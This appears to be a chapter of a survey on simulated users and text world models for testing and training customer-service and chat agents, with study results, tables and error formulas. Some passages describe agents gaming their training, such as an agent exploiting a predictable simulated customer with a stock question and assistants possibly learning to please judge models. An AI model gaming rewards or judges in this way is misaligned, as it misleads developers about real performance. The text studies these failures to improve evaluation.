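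Simulated users often make mistakes. According to *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, human reviewers found simulator errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. The errors made the task impossible in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones. In a new set of phone-support tasks, 16% of conversations had errors, and 6% had errors that made the task impossible. These errors lower an agent's score, while overly cooperative simulated users raise it, so an agent could have the same success rate with simulated and human users because the two faults cancel out.

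The researchers also tried to fix the behaviour by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the outcome gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

#### Open-ended tasks

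*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied vaguer goals than those of the customers in *τ-bench*, who know exactly what they want. Its tasks included planning a trip and choosing a gift. The study compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups also differed in how they gave feedback and in how well they noticed false statements by the assistant. However, the conditions differed somewhat, since people talked to assistants from several companies and had 79 different tasks, while simulated users talked only to GPT models and had 22.

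### Which users the simulator represents

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulator predicts results equally well for different groups of people. The researchers ran the *τ-bench* shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, so the average simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50%. When participants in the United States acted as the customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

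These averages are close, but the simulated rates were far off in both directions for some groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The average gap across all six levels of simulated success was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Some tasks failed five times out of five by bad luck, and a second set of runs with the same simulator would have produced a few successes. Such luck can't explain the differences between groups, because the simulated rates were the same for everyone.

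| Participants | Success rate (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |

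The difference between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 participants.

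The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24% of those with people. People's own mistakes and misunderstandings caused 62% of the failures in their conversations. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's errors and might neglect how well it handles confused customers.

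Changing the simulator's instructions reduced the gap for some groups and increased it for others. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the gap for African American Vernacular English speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the same method increased the gap for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

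### Simulators as graders

In many tests, the simulator also rates the agent's performance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with people's. On a three-option question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's average was higher than people's by 55% of the scale. Its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale, but GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

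People also disagreed with *τ-bench*'s database check. They judged the task successful in 71% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned 1. The researchers conclude that the reward misses much of what users care about. However, the people could also be wrong. A customer may not notice that the agent returned the wrong item, just as satisfied customers in Kongsilp's experiments often thanked an agent that had failed. The two judgements can also differ without either being wrong. When the agent correctly refused a request that broke the shop's policy, the check usually gave a 1 even though the customer didn't get what they wanted. Developers therefore need to measure both whether the agent acted correctly and whether the customer was satisfied.

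Training may improve a simulator's ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested simulators on 909 conversations in which people had rated an assistant's help with maths or writing. The trained simulators' ratings followed the human ratings more closely than did those of models that were only instructed to act as users.

### Limits of the human comparisons

The people in these studies were paid to play a part and had no money at stake. Some of the mistakes blamed on users may have come from participants misreading their instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 remove conversations with poor role-playing. In a check, it rejected 6 of 40 conversations that a researcher had labeled good. Real shops have careless customers too, so this screening may have made the human group easier to serve than the public. The participants in that study all lived in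 the United States, and most spoke English as their main language.

Later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of *τ-bench*. People and simulators faced the same faults, so the comparison between them is still useful, but the success rates are less reliable.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether newer models simulate people better. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an index of 61.7, well below that of the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested later models against 483 of the same human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The agent's success rate differed from that figure by 9 points when GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer and by 21 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. Adding personas from a method called PPol made Gemini more human-like by two measures but widened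 its gap to 34 points.

An agent's score also depends heavily on the choice of simulator. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) paired GPT-5.5 with seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks. GPT-5.5's average score ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini was also the simulator that most often broke its instructions, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the simulated customer is more realistic.

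In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulator had broken at least one of its own rules. Most often, it gave information before the agent asked. This barely changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. The success rate therefore doesn't show that the agent did less of the work. Jain and Sandhu measured only whether simulators followed instructions, so their results can't show which simulator was most like real customers.

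### Simulated websites, tools and text worlds

Developers can simulate the agent's tools and surroundings as well as its users. In *τ-bench*, the database is ordinary program code, so the same action always has the same effect. Writing such a program for a large website may be impractical, and the alternative is a text world model. Like the world models in the previous section, it predicts the result of an action, but it writes the resulting page, tool output or message as text.

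*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, describes four ways to evaluate them. Single-step accuracy measures how often the model predicts the next state correctly. Multi-step consistency measures whether its predictions still fit together after many actions. Behaviour preservation measures whether agents act in the simulated world as they would in the real one. The fourth is the model's usefulness, for example whether an agent improves when it trains or plans with the model.

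The survey cites single-step accuracy of about 99% for simulators of structured worlds such as the ALFWorld household and the SciWorld laboratory. But errors build up over steps, as they do for agents. If errors are independent, a 50-step attempt has a 61% chance of being error-free at 99% accuracy per step, and an 8% chance at 95%. An agent can ignore some errors, such as a wall of the wrong colour, but if the simulator wrongly reports that a refund went through, the rest of the conversation is wrong.

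A world model can also have high average accuracy when its data covers few kinds of behavior. The study behind the 99% figure collected 40,000 to 70,000 attempts by GPT-4o in each environment, so its world model could be much less accurate for an agent that acts differently from GPT-4o. Two world models described in the previous section greatly overestimated how well an agent performed when it acted at random.

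Websites need a different measure because a click may change only a few of a page's thousands of tokens, so a model that simply copied the old page would get almost everything right. Some developers therefore train the model to describe only the change. In one comparison in the survey, these descriptions worked about as well as raw page code for choosing between actions a few steps ahead, but they got worse fastest as the plans became longer.

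### When a flawed simulator can still rank agents

A developer often needs to know only which of two agents is better. Let $e(A)$ be the error in agent A's simulated score. Then

$$J_{\text{sim}}(A) - J_{\text{sim}}(B) = \left[J_{\text{real}}(A) - J_{\text{real}}(B)\right] + \left[e(A) - e(B)\right]$$

If a simulator's errors for two agents are equal, they cancel when the agents are compared. Suppose agent A really succeeds 64% of the time and agent B 55%. A simulator that adds 14 points to each still ranks A first. But B may be poor at asking questions and benefit more from simulated customers who volunteer everything. If the simulator adds 25 points to B and 14 to A, it ranks B first, 80% to 78%. The simulated ranking is most reliable when the real difference is large or the agents have similar strengths and weaknesses.

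The studies with human customers described so far can't test this, because each either tested only one agent with people or wasn't designed to rank agents. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ranked nine agents that help people build things such as apps and games. They replayed 351 real sessions with six simulators and scored each agent by users' reactions, counting acceptance as positive and corrections or rejections as negative. The real ranking came from about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

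The simulator that ranked the nine agents best reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which means it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, assuming no ties. The simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score and resembled real users most closely as a group, but its correlation was only 0.44, or 26 correct pairs. One model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias in its labels toward certain agents could have made the rankings agree more than they should.

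A simulated user can miss a real difference between two agents' results. In one replay, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, while the other supplied only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results perfect.

The researchers also planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether existing evaluation methods gave it lower scores. The behavioural index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none of the faults. The new method detected all ten, but its designers had also chosen the faults. Its measures of group behaviour detected that the simulator was approving broken work only when every conversation had that fault, and did no better than chance when half of them did.

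A simulator that favours one agent can still rank agents roughly as people do. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people emotionally, used two simulators that each gave a higher score to its own model. Their rankings still had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. The largest differences were near the top. Both simulators placed the two models that people ranked first and second in the middle, so a developer using either simulator to choose the best model would have chosen the wrong one.

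To rank web search systems well, a simulator mainly has to recognise relevant results. *SimEval-IR* (2026) found that simulators that considered relevance ranked ten systems well on four datasets, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.77 with the reference rankings. A simulator that considered only a result's position usually did no better than chance. More realistic simulators tended to rank systems better, but the link was moderate. *AutoSim* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.66 on twelve systems, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.90, and attributes the agreement to the simulator's relevance judgements rather than its simulated personality. Both studies used reference rankings based on relevance judgements, so they don't show which system people would prefer after a real search.

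Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The kettle shop could use simulated customers to reject versions that break its refund policy or never find the customer's order. If two versions score within a few points of each other, or one of them offers half refunds, the shop should test both with real customers before choosing.

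## Does fitting the simulator to logged users help?

The kettle shop can also train its agent with simulated customers, whose habits then shape what the agent learns. It can instruct a general-purpose language model to play a customer, or train a model on the customers' side of its log. In the experiment by Wang, Yuan and colleagues, an agent did better after training with a fitted simulator than with an unadjusted one, but a language model also played the user in the test.

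### Role-playing and fitted simulators

A role-playing simulator gets a written instruction that states the user's goal and may include advice on how to behave, such as making vague requests at first. This requires no log, but in *τ-bench* most of these simulators were more cooperative than people, perhaps because developers train language models to be helpful assistants.

A fitted simulator learns to imitate the user rather than the agent. Training raises the probability of each message the user sent, given the user's goal and the conversation so far. The agent's replies appear only as context, so the model learns how users responded to them.

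Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, fitted a 14-billion-parameter model to 268,636 English conversations from WildChat, after another model had summarised the user's goal in each one. They added a marker at the end of every conversation, so the simulator also learned when users leave. Role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation. Fitting lowered the model's perplexity on users' messages from 7.4 to 4.2, roughly the difference between choosing among seven equally likely tokens and choosing among four.

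Even a small fitted model can resemble people closely in some ways. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to simulate people reacted to errors in *τ-bench* almost exactly as people did, and came closer than any other simulator in the comparison.

### How an agent exploits a predictable partner

Suppose the simulated customer recites its whole instruction whenever the agent asks, "Is there anything else I should know?" The agent learns to open with this question and never learns to ask for an order number. It earns high rewards in training, but a real customer answers "no". The training reward therefore doesn't show whether the agent gives better service or has learned a trick that works on one simulator.

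In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more predictable simulator makes this worse. They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer at two temperatures. Temperature $T$ controls randomness by raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at $T = 1$, the more likely one has a probability of 0.98 at $T = 0.1$.

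The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards and learned faster. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in *τ²-Bench*, this agent's score on shopping tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The score stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, so a developer who tested only with that model would have missed the decline. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

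Zeng and colleagues conclude that the low-temperature agent exploited its simulator. Their reward depends on the final state of the database, so the agent couldn't earn it just by pleasing the customer, but it could have found questions that drew out extra hints. The agent may instead have seen too little variety to learn how to handle customers who phrase things differently. Both test customers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that a higher temperature prepares an agent for people.

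### A test with 283 people

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator between copies. Each training conversation lasted up to five turns, and two judge models scored it from 0 to 10. The role-playing and fitted simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw both replies, chose one and continued from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

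| Comparison | First assistant's win rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fitted simulator vs untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fitted simulator vs trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulator brought no detectable benefit, while training with the fitted one brought a moderate benefit. However, the role-playing simulator was the simplest of the three that the researchers built. It also made up its opening requests, whereas the fitted simulator started from real ones, so the real openings may explain part of the difference.

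#### Real openings, personas and size

The researchers compared more versions on WildBench, using 1,024 real WildChat conversations kept out of training. Each assistant wrote one reply per conversation, and three other models checked the reply against a list of requirements.

| Training | Simulator's parameters (billions) | Win rate over untrained (%) | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.1 |
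| Role-playing, invented openings | 14 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 14 | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Role-playing, real openings and varied personas | 14 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| The same, newer model | 14 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| The same, newer model | 32 | 63.3 | 59.2 |
| Fitted | 7 | 67.9 | 60.7 |
| Fitted | 14 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| Fitted | 32 | 75.0 | 64.8 |
| Fixed conversations, no simulator | – | 67.9 | 61.0 |

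The assistant trained with the original 14-billion-parameter fitted simulator met 7.9 points more of the requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-player. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points and personas for another 1.1. The remaining 3.8 points are the fitted simulator's lead over the best role-player of the same generation and size. The fitted simulator's lead over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. The human study covered only writing, so its result may not apply to technical tasks.

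Using a larger role-playing model made little difference. Among fitted simulators, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version beat the one trained with the 14-billion version in 56.8% of direct comparisons. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters brought no clear gain, although perplexity fell by 0.63, compared with 0.21 from 14 to 32 billion. How well a simulator predicts logged messages is therefore an unreliable guide to how much an agent will learn from it.

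The assistant in the last row was trained without a simulator. It wrote single replies at many points in real WildChat conversations, and the judges scored each reply. It beat the assistants trained with the three original role-players and matched the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fitted simulator, which raises the question of whether a developer needs a simulator. However, WildBench suits this method because it also asks for one reply to a fixed history, and it can't credit a question that leads to a better reply two turns later. The human study didn't include this assistant.

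#### Testing with other simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant in whole conversations with five simulators. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because it is easier to score well with some simulators than with others. The last simulator was trained on a separate, later part of WildChat, in which users mostly talked to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini.

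| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Role-playing, invented openings | Role-playing, real openings | Role-playing, personas | Fixed conversations | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, invented openings | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
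| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player gained 20.0 points when tested with that role-player but only 12.0 with the fitted simulator. The one trained with the fitted simulator gained about 20 points or more with every partner. It also beat the assistant trained on fixed conversations in every row, by 0.9 to 2.2 points, which suggests that practising whole conversations helps slightly.

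Even tests with fitted simulators can overstate progress. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player beat the untrained one by about 12 points with both fitted simulators, yet people showed no preference for it. The people had different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the scores in the table also came from the same models that judged the training conversations, so the assistants may have learned to get high scores from those models.

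The score gap between training partners also grew in later turns when the fitted simulator was the test user. Scores fell as conversations went on, and they fell faster for the assistant trained with a role-player that used real openings. The gap stayed roughly constant when that role-player was the test user. The widening gap is consistent with compounding error, but longer conversations may also involve harder requests. In the human study, the advantage from training with the fitted simulator tended to grow over the five turns, but the estimates for single turns were imprecise.

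### Nine unfamiliar simulated users

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did more than train a simulator to imitate logged messages. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the user's side of human conversations. They then trained it to reason privately before writing, using records in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they rewarded it for 13 behaviours common among real users, such as changing requirements or ignoring a clarifying question.

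The researchers trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. A third agent also received coaching. After each of its conversations, a model turned the simulator's private thoughts and next message into advice, and training reinforced the tokens that this advice made more likely. The table shows average scores across eight environments, three of which the agents had not trained in. The nine test users were five general-purpose models and four models built to simulate people.

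| Test users | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 25.99 | 29.43 | 30.83 |
| Four purpose-built simulators | 26.24 | 29.68 | 31.42 |
| All nine | 26.10 | 29.54 | 31.09 |

Training the agent with MIMESIS instead of GPT-5.5 raised its score with every test user, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The average gain was the same for both groups, so the agent did not improve only with simulators like the one it trained with. Even with GPT-5.6 as the test user, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 31.10, compared with 26.85 for the one trained with GPT-5.5.

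The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting, because MIMESIS also had the reasoning data and the 13 behaviours. The table has no score for the agent before training, so it can't show whether training with GPT-5.5 helped or harmed it. All nine test users were language models, and one of them, Osim-8B, had trained on many of the same simulation tasks as MIMESIS.

Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of *τ-bench* tasks when people played the customers, but in 82% to 84% when three leading models did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people and a GPT-5.2 agent, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different agents.

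### What the simulator knows about a new agent

A log records how users responded to old assistants, so a simulator fitted to the kettle shop's log has to extrapolate to predict how customers would react to a half refund. It can be wrong about the same replies as a value estimate learned from that log. As training changes the agent, its conversations may also become less like those used to fit the simulator, and the agent may learn replies that work only because the simulator wrongly predicts how customers would react.

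#### Labels that contain the old agent's mistakes

Developers often want to choose the kind of user they simulate. They label each logged conversation after it ends (for example, "customer became frustrated") and train the simulator to write messages that fit the label. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that such labels carry the old agent's behaviour into the simulator.

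In their example, an agent recommends one of two products. Customers buy the good one 80% of the time and the poor one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations have the label "bought". A new agent always recommends the good product, so its true success rate is 80%. But if the developer assigns labels at the logged rate, the simulator instructs half of the simulated customers to buy and half to leave, and the simulated success rate stays at 50% whatever the agent recommends.

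Reweighting the simulated conversations can correct this in principle, but as with importance weighting, the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the mismatch adds a variance of at least $\eta$ at each turn, the variance of the weights after $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this lower bound is about 0.6 after 5 turns and 5.7 after 20.

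The researchers tested two remedies with shopping assistants. One gives the simulator the new agent's instructions. The other replaces the fixed label with a description of the user's mood and intentions, which the simulator updates at every turn using only what has happened so far. The researchers fitted simulators to conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four others. The table shows the results for an unusually terse one.

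| Users | Words per message | Negative sentiment (%) | Gradual refinement of the request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9 | 41.3 |
| Simulator with fixed labels | 25.4 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Fixed labels and agent's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4 | 32.6 |
| Updated states | 14.1 | 18.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated states and agent's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2 | 40.9 |

Both remedies helped, and together they brought the results very close to the human figures. But the new assistants differed mainly in style, and these measures don't show whether the simulated customers would buy the same products as people. The simulator by Suh and colleagues may have a milder version of the labelling problem, because its summaries of users' goals came from whole conversations. A goal such as "write a shorter email" may have arisen only because the old assistant's draft was too long.

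#### From a good agent to a bad one

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested a larger change in the assistant's behaviour. They had 897 people shop for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one that also searched the catalogue badly. Simulators trained only on conversations with the helpful assistant then talked to the confusing one. They showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. A simulator given only written instructions adapted less realistically.

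This is encouraging evidence that a fitted simulator can extrapolate. But frustration with an obviously bad assistant is easy to predict, and people may already have shown some of it when the helpful assistant made mistakes. A classifier trained on all the simulators could also still tell their conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy, and one that only counted words and word pairs reached 92%.

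*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) proposes a test for simulated users of coding agents that needs no new human data. The test finds actions that the real user objected to, then replays the session with one agent that repeats them and another that avoids them. If the simulator is faithful, the second agent should succeed more and need less effort from the user. The test works only for mistakes that appear in the log, so it couldn't show whether simulated customers respond realistically to a half refund.

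### Limiting the simulator's errors

One option is to start from a real conversation and simulate only the next few turns. Under the earlier bound, a gap of 0.02 per turn between simulated and real users could change the return by up to 1.1 over 10 turns, but by at most $0.02 \times (2 + 1) = 0.06$ over two. However, the agent then practises continuing conversations that another assistant began, and the simulation may end before a question the agent asks proves useful. Suh and colleagues suggest this method but tested only a limited form, in which the opening request was real.

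The developer can also release the agent to some users, add their conversations to the log and refit the simulator. This supplies the missing responses, as DAgger does for imitation, but it brings back the cost and risk of using real people. Between releases, the developer could fit several simulators to the same log and flag replies on which their predictions differ, though, as with other ensembles, this would miss any mistake the simulators share.

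Varied simulators make it harder for an agent to rely on the quirks of any one simulator. Higher temperature helped in *LOGIGEN*, and personas helped slightly in the WildBench comparison. But variety is useful only if it includes what real users do. For example, ten simulated customers with different moods could all respond to half refunds in ways that real customers don't.

Regular tests with people are the most direct check, and they can be fairly cheap when the task is harmless. Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10, or about $2,830 in total. With a margin of error of around four percentage points, they could distinguish a 58% win rate from 50%, but not 52% from 50%. Halving that margin would take about four times as many people, so a developer who tested every small update this way often couldn't tell whether it helped.
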